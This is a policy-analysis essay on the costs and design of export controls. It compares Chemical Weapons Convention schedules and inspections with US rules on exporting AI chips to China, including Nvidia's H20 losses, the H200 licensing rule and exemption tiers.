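Some buyers decide not to buy because the control has raised the price. Economists usually estimate the loss from these abandoned purchases as half the price rise times the number of purchases, since some of these buyers barely wanted the good at the old price and others were almost willing to pay the new one. The price rise is proportionally largest for small orders. A $500 check adds 0.01 percent to the cost of a $5 million server order, but 50 percent to the cost of a $1,000 order of chemicals.

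### The cost of stopping one diverted unit

Let N be the number of lawful transactions in a year, c the cost of paperwork, checks and delay for each, and W the value of the lawful trade lost. Let D be the number of units that forbidden buyers try to divert and e the share of them that the control stops. Then:

Cost per diverted unit stopped = (cN + W) ÷ (eD)

Suppose a control adds $500 to the cost of each lawful transaction, stops 50 of the 100 units that forbidden buyers try to divert, and prevents no lawful trade. With 1,000 lawful transactions, the control costs $500,000, or $10,000 per unit stopped. With 100,000 lawful transactions, it still stops 50 units but costs $50 million, or $1 million per unit stopped.

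The hundredfold rise depends on holding diversion at 100 units. If diversion grew with the trade, to 10,000 units, the cost would stay at $10,000 per unit. So the formula supports the premise only for goods whose illicit demand is independent of the lawful market. That independence is plausible for nerve-agent precursors, because selling more herbicide doesn't make more people want to poison others, but less plausible for chips, which Chinese AI companies want for much the same commercial reasons as American companies do. Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, growing slightly faster than lawful sales.

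The number of transactions can also be small in a very large market. Suppose the 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 moved in 13,000 shipments of 1,000 each. Suppose also that checking every shipment would have stopped a tenth of the 480,000 units that Epoch AI estimates smugglers obtained. At $500 a check, the cost would be about $135 per unit stopped. At $50,000 a check, it would be about $13,500, half the reported price of an H200. The shipment size and success rate are guesses, but they would have to be far off for the cost of paperwork to become the main objection to controlling chips.

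The formula gives an average, which can hide the high cost of stopping additional units. In the example with 1,000 transactions, suppose that doubling the spending on each check raises the share stopped from 50 to 60 percent. The average cost rises from $10,000 to about $16,700 per unit stopped, which may look tolerable, but the ten extra units cost $50,000 each to stop.

### The chemical industry's bill

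The chemical industry is a good test of how much paperwork controls create for lawful businesses, because the Chemical Weapons Convention put this very large civilian industry under routine reporting and inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for Congress before the United States ratified the treaty, reports that the major chemical companies supported the treaty but feared that compliance would cost significantly more than officials assumed. The office expected the reporting to add only marginally to large firms' paperwork and to weigh proportionately more on small firms. Inspectors would want data that companies did not already collect for management or other regulators, and would want it sooner.

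The chemical industry worried most about losing trade secrets, because the inspectors would include nationals of competitor countries. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this risk real but manageable. Companies could cover sensitive equipment and negotiate the terms of a visit in advance, and spies had many other ways to get a company's secrets.

Official estimates followed six years later, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999). (The bureau is now called BIS.) It expected the following reporting burden in the first year:

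| Type of chemical | Companies | Hours per company | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 36 | 10.6 | 382 |
| Schedule 2 | 62 | 11.9 | 738 |
| Schedule 3 | 156 | 2.5 | 390 |
| Organic chemicals on none of the lists | 1,911 | 5.3 | 10,128 |

Advance notices of Schedule 1 transfers added 18 hours. As the premise predicts, the unlisted organic chemicals, which pose the least danger, account for 87 percent of the total because so many companies make them.

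The financial cost to industry, however, was small. At $27 an hour plus overheads, all the declarations together came to about $378,000, or $174 each. The bureau estimated that hosting an inspection would cost a company $54,172 and expected 40 inspections a year, which brought industry's total to about $2.5 million. That was about 0.004 percent of the $60 billion of chemicals that American companies were exporting each year. The government expected to spend about $5.5 million on processing the forms and escorting the inspectors, more than twice as much as industry.

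Inspections made up 85 percent of industry's costs, and their number does not have to rise with the size of the industry. If the number of plants doubled, inspectors could still make 40 visits and visit each plant half as often. The cost of a control that samples transactions can therefore grow much more slowly than the trade it covers.

These estimates are based on little evidence. The reporting hours come from a field test with nine companies, only two of which handled Schedule 3 chemicals, and the inspection costs come from two mock inspections. The hourly wage is a federal employee's. The bureau left out lost trade secrets and the time managers could have spent on profitable work, saying it could not quantify such indirect costs. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, testified in 2000 that the inspection costs companies reported varied widely, partly because the companies counted different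 things. But even if the true burden was ten times the bureau's figure, it was 0.04 percent of exports.

Members of the treaty also avoided losing some trade, because its ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members took effect in April 2000. If the United States had stayed out, its companies could no longer have sold those chemicals to most of their main customers, so W was arguably negative for an American exporter.

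Nuclear inspection also costs little relative to the size of the industry it covers. The IAEA spends about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and the world's reactors generate more than 2,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is less than ten US cents per megawatt-hour, for electricity that typically sells for tens of dollars. Operators bear costs of their own, but those would have to be many times larger to affect the price of power much.

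### Nvidia's H20 losses

Chip controls have cost far more, nearly all of it through blocked sales. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended later that month, about 10 percent of its $44.1 billion revenue. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. Nvidia told investors it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, according to AllMind's transcript, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia projected another $8 billion of lost revenue for the following quarter.

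Nvidia lost at most $10.5 billion on those two quarters' sales. Adding all three figures would give $15 billion but count some losses twice, because the charge is what Nvidia had spent or committed to spend on chips, and the missing sales would have paid for those chips. The loss on an H20 already made is the revenue it would have brought, while the loss on one not yet made is that revenue minus the cost of making it.

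The charge was so large because most of Nvidia's H20 stock was worth little to buyers outside China, and the government gave the company no grace period in which to sell it. Nvidia slightly overstated the problem when it told investors that the chip had no market outside China, since it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere the next quarter. Nvidia had initially expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion but found that it could reuse some materials.

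China's share of Nvidia's revenue has since shrunk. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 13 percent of revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is 2 percent of the $115.8 billion Nvidia reported for the quarter.

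Most of this decline in share came from growth elsewhere. Nvidia's quarterly sales of data-centre chips to China fell by about half, from $4.6 billion to $2.4 billion, while its total revenue rose 2.6-fold. Total revenue grew by $19.6 billion in the latest quarter, eight times the $2.4 billion in sales to China.

### Scarcity

This growth suggests the main objection to treating refused sales as a cost. If other lawful buyers will take every chip Nvidia can make, a chip that it isn't allowed to sell to Alibaba goes to Microsoft instead. Nvidia loses only the difference in price, which could be zero, and it gains if Microsoft pays more. In the formula, W is then close to zero even if officials refuse many sales.

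By early 2026 AI chips seemed to meet the condition. The Institute for Progress collected evidence on three inputs that every advanced AI chip needs: logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor) and the advanced packaging that joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity. All three main makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026, and one of them, Micron, said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for memory. TSMC also had more packaging orders than it could fill through at least mid-2026. Some customers were reportedly offering double the usual price for wafers.

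Nvidia took losses on the H20 even though it was already growing by 69 percent a year. Because chips were scarce, it could use its future wafers and memory for products that other customers wanted once the restriction was in force, but it could not convert the H20s it had already made. If this explains the losses, the loss from forbidding a specialised product is largely a one-off, and its size depends on how much notice the seller gets.

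The same control will cost sellers more when supply catches up with demand, because a refused sale will again mean an idle production line. New memory plants at SK Hynix and Micron are not due to reach mass production until at least 2027. Repeated refusals may also drive customers to local rivals, a loss this calculation leaves out.

### The January 2026 rule

When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it made scarcity a legal test. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Applications get case-by-case review if the exporter certifies, with supporting data, that:

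- the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers for use in the United States;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and the recipient will screen anyone who uses them remotely;
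- an independent American laboratory with no stake in the deal will test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The exporter must also describe the recipient's physical security and list certain remote users, including any from China, Russia or Iran. Without these certifications, the old presumption of denial applies.

The cap is cumulative. It compares the total processing power of a given model shipped to China with the total shipped to American customers, from the model's launch to the date of the application. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025 and that three-quarters of them went to the United States. Half of the American share is roughly 790,000 chips. Allowing for errors in the sales data and for AMD's chip, the institute puts the cap at about one million chips. Those chips would provide about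 four times the AI computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. The cap is unlikely to rise much, because American customers have moved on to newer models.

BIS's estimate of the rule's burden covers only paperwork. It expects 100 more licence applications a year at 29.7 minutes each, which should come to about 50 hours, though BIS gives the increase as 28.3 hours. Either figure is very small compared with the value of the trade. The estimate leaves out most of what the exporter has to do, including the laboratory tests, the security arrangements and the search for data on every American order.

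It also leaves out the 25 percent tariff that, AsiaOne reports, the United States charges on eligible chips imported for re-export to China. H200s come from Taiwan. On a chip valued at $27,000, the tariff is $6,750, more than a month's delay would cost. The tariff is more a transfer to the US Treasury than a waste of resources, but it still raises the price that somebody in the trade has to pay.

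A $2.5 million chemical rule received a much more thorough cost assessment in 1999 than a rule affecting billions of dollars of chip sales did in 2026. In both cases the agency relied on national security benefits it did not measure.

### When exports displace American orders

The rule includes no method for telling whether a sale to China would delay an American order. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress proposed one that treats chips in stock separately from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

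Selling chips from stock to China displaces American customers only if some of them would have bought the chips at the same price. The public evidence on this is mixed. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s combined fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s late that year, which suggests weak demand. But cloud companies were renting out every H200 they had, and the rental price had risen by a quarter in a year. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 was also below the US online price of $30,000 to $34,000, so some Americans might have bought H200s at the Chinese price. But large customers negotiate private discounts and may already have been paying less than $27,000. The institute found only weak public evidence of displacement and drew up questions that BIS could ask applicants.

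New production is a clearer case. The institute argues that making an H200 for China displaces a chip for an American customer if the two chips share an input, that input is scarce, and an American order would otherwise have used it. It found strong evidence for all three conditions. The H200 uses the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's newer B200, and TSMC's advanced production lines share 85 to 90 percent of their tools. The best evidence for the third condition is that in early March 2026, while waiting for Chinese import approvals, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips for American customers. By then Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China, which the institute thinks probably displaced chips for American customers.

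On this analysis, exporting an H200 takes more computing power from American users than it gives China. An H200 contains six stacks of memory and a B200 eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could supply 75,000 B200s. A B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, against 15,800 for an H200. The memory in one H200 could therefore support about 27,000 of performance in B200s, or 1.7 times what the H200 provides. This is an upper limit, which would apply only if memory makers could not expand output at all.

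The trade is closer to even for the seller. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Three-quarters of that is $22,500 to $30,000, and the H200 sells for about $27,000. So Nvidia loses little if the government refuses the sale of a newly made H200, provided that memory is what limits production.

If BIS applied its certification strictly, it would reject most sales of newly made H200s and approve many sales from stock, so it would mostly block the sales whose loss costs Nvidia least. That is a sensible way to hold down W, but it has little to do with danger, because an H200 is just as useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory whether or not an American customer wanted it first.

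### Losses that come from the buyer's government

Few licensed H200s have reached mainland China, and American rules are only part of the reason. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that very few had arrived. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, so their allowances could total a million chips, close to the institute's estimate of the cap.

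At $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter represents about 90,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the cap. AsiaOne reports that another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the same price, those are worth about $16 billion. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason. It still had American permission to sell them (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

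The drop in Nvidia's Chinese revenue is therefore a poor measure of what American controls cost in 2026. Nvidia would have lost some of these sales even if BIS had dropped its licence requirements, but it might have kept others, since Beijing's wish to do without American chips is partly a response to the controls. The cause is much clearer for the H20, because sales stopped when the American restriction took effect, after Chinese buyers had already placed their orders.

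### Setting the cost against the harm

A control is worth having if the expected harm from a diverted unit is greater than the cost of stopping the diversion. That harm can be very large, so none of these figures is enough to conclude that a control costs too much. For goods that are dangerous only above a certain amount, such as fissile material, the comparison has to use that amount instead of a single unit.

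The chemical rules pass this test easily on modest assumptions. In 1999 they were expected to cost American industry and the US government about $8 million a year, or around $16 million in today's money. US agencies now value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. Even ignoring injuries, the rules would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented one attack as deadly as the one on the Tokyo subway every ten years, though nobody can show that they do.

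Whether chip controls are worth their cost depends almost entirely on guesses about harm. A control that costs $10 billion a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point. The control is far too expensive if Chinese access to H200s raises that probability by a hundredth of a point, but well worth its cost if access raises it by five points. Cost estimates are uncertain by a factor of perhaps two or three, while harm estimates could easily differ by a factor of several hundred.

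Two analysts with the same data can disagree about whether $10 billion of refused chip sales is a cost of the control or a measure of how well it works. Refusing a sale of phosphorus trichloride either loses lawful trade or prevents harm, depending on what the buyer would have made with it. Blocking Nvidia from selling a chip to a Chinese AI company can do both. Nvidia records the sale as lost revenue, while supporters of the control count it as a dangerous chip kept from the buyer.

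For the same reason, it is hard to reduce the losses from refused sales. A grace period in April 2025 would have let Nvidia ship the $2.5 billion of H20s it had ready, but it would also have given China chips that the government wanted to withhold. By contrast, makers of unlisted organic chemicals spent thousands of hours on declarations that each added very little security, and a government can reduce that burden by exempting low-risk trade.

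## Exempting low-risk trade

Regulators usually sort sales of a dangerous good by product, quantity, buyer or purpose, and reserve licences and inspections for the classes that worry them most. If the sorting works, the burden of a control depends on the size of the risky part of the market, and a large lawful trade adds much less to it than the first premise assumes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked this way since it took effect in 1997, and the United States has tried several versions of this approach for chips since 2023.

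### The Convention's schedules

The Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed on one of the three schedules. The schedules determine who must report to the inspectorate and who may be inspected. The drafters sorted chemicals partly by danger and partly by the size of their civilian market. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for dangerous chemicals that industry does not make "in large commercial quantities", and Schedule 3 is for those it may make in quantities that large.

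Schedule 1 includes sarin, the mustard gases and the precursors used in the last step of making nerve agents. A member state may hold these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Any production above 10 kg a year must take place in a single small facility that the government has approved. Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to other member states, usually after 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

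Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors, including thiodiglycol. A plant must declare its activity if it makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of such a precursor in a year, and inspectors may visit if the amount exceeds 10 tonnes. The limits are lower for the three toxic agents on the list.

Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention includes phosphorus trichloride and phosgene. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Only producers have to declare these chemicals, and only above 30 tonnes a year.

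A fourth class covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a factory equipped to make a complicated pesticide could probably make a nerve agent. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

| Class | Example | Declaration above | Inspection above | Inspections a year | Sites open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g (research and medical laboratories) | Any declared facility | 11 | About 25 |
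| Schedule 2 precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 42 (all of Schedule 2) | About 200 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 19 | About 350 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Isopropanol | 200 tonnes (30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes | 169 | About 4,300 |

The inspection figures are for a typical year shortly before the pandemic, and the site counts are approximate. At that rate, inspectors would visit a Schedule 1 facility about every two years, a Schedule 2 site every five, and a plant making unlisted chemicals every 25. They may also stay longer at a Schedule 2 site (96 hours) than at a Schedule 3 site (24 hours).

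The rules therefore get lighter as commercial volume rises, even when the danger does not fall. Phosphorus trichloride has a declaration threshold 30 times higher than thiodiglycol's, although it is a raw material for sarin, which is far more lethal than the mustard gas made from thiodiglycol. This gives some support to the second premise, since a large industry did obtain exemptions. But those exemptions were negotiated into the original treaty, and its tonnage thresholds have not changed since.

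### Thiodiglycol under the rules

An ink factory that uses 800 kg of thiodiglycol a year has no duties under the Convention. If it expands to 5 tonnes, it must report the amount and the purpose to its government, which passes the declaration to the inspectorate. At 12 tonnes, inspectors can visit and compare the factory's records with the contents of its tanks.

Suppose the finished ink is 25 percent thiodiglycol. Member states have agreed that nobody needs to declare a mixture containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical, so a printer can use any amount of this ink without reporting it. (For the toxic agents on Schedule 2, the exemption starts at 1 percent.)

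Export rules depend on the destination. The Convention forbids the factory to send drums of thiodiglycol to Egypt, which has not joined. It also forbids drums of the ink, which exceeds the 10 percent limit on thiodiglycol in mixtures sold to non-members. The factory can send the same ink if it is packaged for retail sale. It could sell Egypt a Schedule 3 chemical once the Egyptian government had certified the end user, the purpose and the quantity, and promised not to re-export it. The treaty requires no licence for sales to member states, though governments in the Australia Group require their own export licences.

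### The Diffusion Rule's tiers

American export rules for chips began to differ by product with the October 2023 update. It kept the licence requirement for the most capable chips, required only a notification for some chips just below the threshold, and exempted chips for consumer applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

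The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted buyers as well. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in any country, then made exceptions according to the destination, the quantity and the buyer's security. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes three tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy as many chips as they liked for use within the tier.
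- Tier 2 was most of the world. Each country could import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027.
- Tier 3 was China and other countries under a US arms embargo, where BIS would presume that it should refuse an application.

Even some Tier 1 buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the tier or rent them to users outside it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. If an order exceeded 253 million units of total processing performance, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

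The low-volume exception let a Tier 2 buyer acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence if BIS received a notification. These purchases did not count towards the country's cap.

Larger buyers could apply for trusted status. BIS already had a scheme for "validated end users", who can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and in 2024 it opened the scheme to data centres. The Diffusion Rule split the scheme in two. One part, the universal authorisation, let a Tier 1 company build in Tier 2 countries after meeting 19 requirements on matters such as staff vetting, record-keeping and the disposal of old chips. An American company with this status still had to keep at least half of its AI computing capacity in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would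 probably exceed the 7 percent limit.

A Tier 2 company could apply for a national authorisation, which four federal departments would review. If approved, it could hold up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. The 2027 limit was more than six times what its whole country could import under the ordinary cap.

BIS can also withdraw trusted status. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) appeared alongside a rule that removed companies from the validated end-user programme.

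The limits would have tightened without any change in the text, because they were fixed amounts of computing power and chips were improving. CSIS calculates that the 1,699 H100s allowed under the low-volume exception equal fewer than 750 of Nvidia's B200 chips and about 450 of the later GB300. Limits on chemicals do not tighten in this way, because a tonne of thiodiglycol makes as much mustard gas as it did in 1997.

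### The November 2026 rule

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule has fewer tiers and relies more on who owns the buyer. It contains two licence requirements with different exemptions.

One country-based rule covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and transfers within those countries, but not sales to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or other party making the transfer must file the reports on which this exclusion depends. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials.

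The other requirement, on remote access, depends on use and applies worldwide. Its threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. The exporter needs a licence if it knows of the intended use when it ships the chips. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs one. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems are exempt. The exclusion for American buyers applies only to the country requirement, so an American company in Johor that rents out this much capacity to a Chinese developer still falls under the remote-access requirement.

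The rule also narrows an exemption for chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers and packagers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre product unless its designer is approved or authorised, or the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

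### Shares of trade outside review

Nobody publishes the share of trade that each exemption removes from review, but rough estimates are possible.

For phosphorus trichloride, the 30-tonne threshold is 0.01 percent of world output. Even a hundred plants just below it would together make only 1 percent of the world's supply, so nearly all production is subject to declaration. But users are exempt, so the inspectorate sees none of their purchases. In any given year, inspectors do not visit about 96 percent of the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

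The Diffusion Rule would have exempted about half of the foreign trade in AI chips by destination alone, assuming that new sales follow existing capacity. CSIS cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put over 50 percent of AI data-centre capacity in the United States and over 75 percent in Tier 1 as a whole, so the allies in Tier 1 had roughly half of the capacity outside the United States. The rule also had a low-volume exception, and the White House said in January 2025 that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to qualify. Those orders probably contained a small minority of the chips, given that five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

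All five of those companies are American, so they can avoid the country licence in the November 2026 rule by having their suppliers file reports. Owners who could need that licence hold at most 29 percent of the world's capacity, and much of that capacity is outside the five countries.

In Malaysia itself the exempt share is smaller. Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* says that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have invested $23.3 billion there. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts all data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion, which implies an American share of about 23 percent. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister has also cited a $15 billion Google project. If Mallesons' total excludes that project, the share rises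 to 38 percent. Investment includes land and buildings as well as chips, so the exempt share of chip purchases could be quite different. Still, most of Malaysia's trade probably now needs a licence.

The exemption for recommender systems could be large. In The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025), an investment manager called Chinese companies the main clients of Malaysian data centres. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and depends on recommender systems, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, according to CSIS. That much power could run more than 400,000 H100s, though not all of it will go to AI chips. ByteDance also trains large AI models, which the exemption does not cover.

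### Order splitting

Any exemption for small amounts gives buyers a reason to split large orders. How well this works depends on whether the limit applies to a country or to each buyer:

| Exemption or allowance | Limit | Applies to each | Quantity of concern | Exempt units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium exempt from IAEA safeguards | 1 kg | Country | 8 kg (one bomb) | Splitting does not help |
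| Schedule 1 chemicals | 1 tonne | Country | 1,300 tonnes (Syria's declared stock) | Splitting does not help |
| Thiodiglycol, declaration | 1 tonne | Plant | 1,300 tonnes | 1,300 |
| Phosphorus trichloride, declaration | 30 tonnes | Plant | 1,300 tonnes | 44 |
| AI chips, Diffusion Rule | 1,699 H100-equivalents | Buyer | 100,000 (frontier cluster) | 59 |
| AI chips, November 2026 rule | About 760 H100-equivalents | Data centre or linked group | 100,000 | 132 |

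The nuclear exemption is far below the quantity of concern, and it limits each state's total, so a state cannot exempt more material by dividing it among laboratories. The Diffusion Rule also had a cap for each country, but it did not count low-volume purchases toward the cap. Thirty buyers at the low-volume limit could together have imported more than the whole national allocation.

The chemical thresholds offer no protection against a small attack. Thirty tonnes of phosphorus trichloride is enough for 300 attacks, even allowing a generous 100 kg for each. The treaty's reporting system is meant to reveal a state arsenal, so stopping a cult depends on national laws and on sellers who notice an odd customer.

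The best evidence of splitting comes from pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that is also a precursor of methamphetamine. In 2006 a US federal law limited how much each customer could buy in a day and in a month. Methamphetamine makers responded by sending groups of people from pharmacy to pharmacy, each buying a legal amount. The number of methamphetamine lab incidents that police recorded fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007 as state and federal limits took effect, then rose to around 15,000 by 2010. GAO attributed the rise partly to this split buying and partly to a simpler recipe that needed less pseudoephedrine.

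In its November 2026 rule, BIS tried to prevent splitting by adding up the capacity of data centres that share resources and balance work as one system. Morrison Foerster expects companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s at each of 143 unconnected sites without crossing the threshold, but it would have trouble training one large model on them, because training needs fast connections between chips. Splitting therefore hinders a renter of chips much more than a buyer of chemicals, who can empty many small drums into one vat. Smugglers of physical chips can likewise combine small shipments in one building.

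### False descriptions

Exemptions also reward lying about what is being sold, who is buying it or why. In 1989 the Maryland company Alcolac pleaded guilty to an export violation after thiodiglycol it had sold reached Iran under papers naming other destinations. Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients for its sarin through front companies.

Chip smugglers use similar methods. In December 2025, US prosecutors said a network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They said its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and that shipping papers listed the chips as generic computer parts.

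The recommender exemption depends more on the buyer's honesty than any of the chemical exemptions do. An inspector can test a drum for thiodiglycol, but checking whether a cluster is running a recommender system is harder, because the same chips can rank videos in the morning and train a language model at night, and the evidence of how they were used is in the operator's own records.

### Risk in the exempt class

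The classes that regulators exempt sometimes include dangerous substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Making them as weapons was already illegal, but until then the reporting duties of Schedule 1 did not apply to them.

Isopropanol is a sarin ingredient, but it is on no schedule, and it is such a common solvent that controlling it everywhere would be impractical. The European Union instead controlled it for one destination, requiring licences for concentrated isopropanol sent to Syria. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies that had shipped at least 96 tonnes there without licences.

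For chips, the largest exemption was remote access. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At that time, cloud customers could not rent anything like a modern AI cluster. ChinaTalk estimates that the exemption later gave Chinese companies more than twice as much computing capacity as smuggling did.

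Exempting countries caused similar problems. Before November 2026, a Singaporean or Malaysian company generally needed no licence to receive advanced chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia and Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have been sent on to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

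The boundary of the exempt class can also become unclear by accident. Since 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed a licence wherever they operate. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS did not settle the question until 31 May 2026.

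### The case for concentrated review

Defenders of exemptions reply that officials have limited time and catch more diversions when they spend it on risky trade. Suppose 20 of 10,000 shipments are diversions, and an agency can check 1,000 shipments. If a check always detects a diversion, checking 1,000 shipments at random finds two on average. If 15 of the 20 are in a high-risk class of 1,000 shipments, checking only that class finds all 15.

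In this example, the high-risk class has a tenth of the shipments, so concentrating checks on it catches more diversions than checking at random as long as it contains more than a tenth of the diversions. Exemptions can therefore let through a good deal of diversion and still be better than random checks. CSIS interprets the Diffusion Rule similarly, as an admission that BIS could not police every buyer and an attempt to funnel chips into "narrow, auditable corridors".

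The reply is weaker if smugglers can change class. If 19 of the 20 diversions move to the exempt class, the concentrated checks find one and the random sample still finds two. Changing class is difficult when the class depends on chemistry, because sarin requires particular ingredients and smugglers can't simply substitute exempt ones. It is much easier when the class depends on where a company is registered or what it says it will do with a chip. In this respect, chips are less suited to exemptions than chemicals, whatever the size of the two markets.

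The Convention partly addresses this problem by keeping some random checks in the low-risk class. About 70 percent of its industry inspections are at plants that make unlisted chemicals, though each plant's chance of a visit is small. No routine industry inspection has publicly exposed a weapons programme, so it is hard to tell whether these visits deter anyone. BIS has mostly responded to shifts in smuggling routes by changing which trade counts as low-risk. If smugglers move from Malaysia to a country that isn't on the list, the Commerce Secretary can add that country, but each addition brings more innocent buyers under review.

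## Finding diversion inside a large lawful trade

After a government decides which trade to review, its officials still have to recognise diversions. Premise 3 is that this gets harder as the lawful trade grows. Officials can screen orders before the goods ship, or check afterwards that buyers still have what they bought. A large market hinders both methods, though for different reasons and to very different degrees for plutonium, chemicals and chips.

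### Screening orders

Suppose officials flag every order that looks suspicious. Let p be the share of orders that are illicit, h the hit rate (the share of illicit orders that they flag) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of lawful orders that they flag). Then:

Share of flagged orders that are illicit = ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

With a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 10,000 orders give these results:

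| Illicit orders | Illicit orders flagged | Lawful orders flagged | Share of flags that are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |

The screen is equally good in every row. In the last row, investigators would have to open about 550 files to find one smuggler, and most would stop taking the flags seriously long before that.

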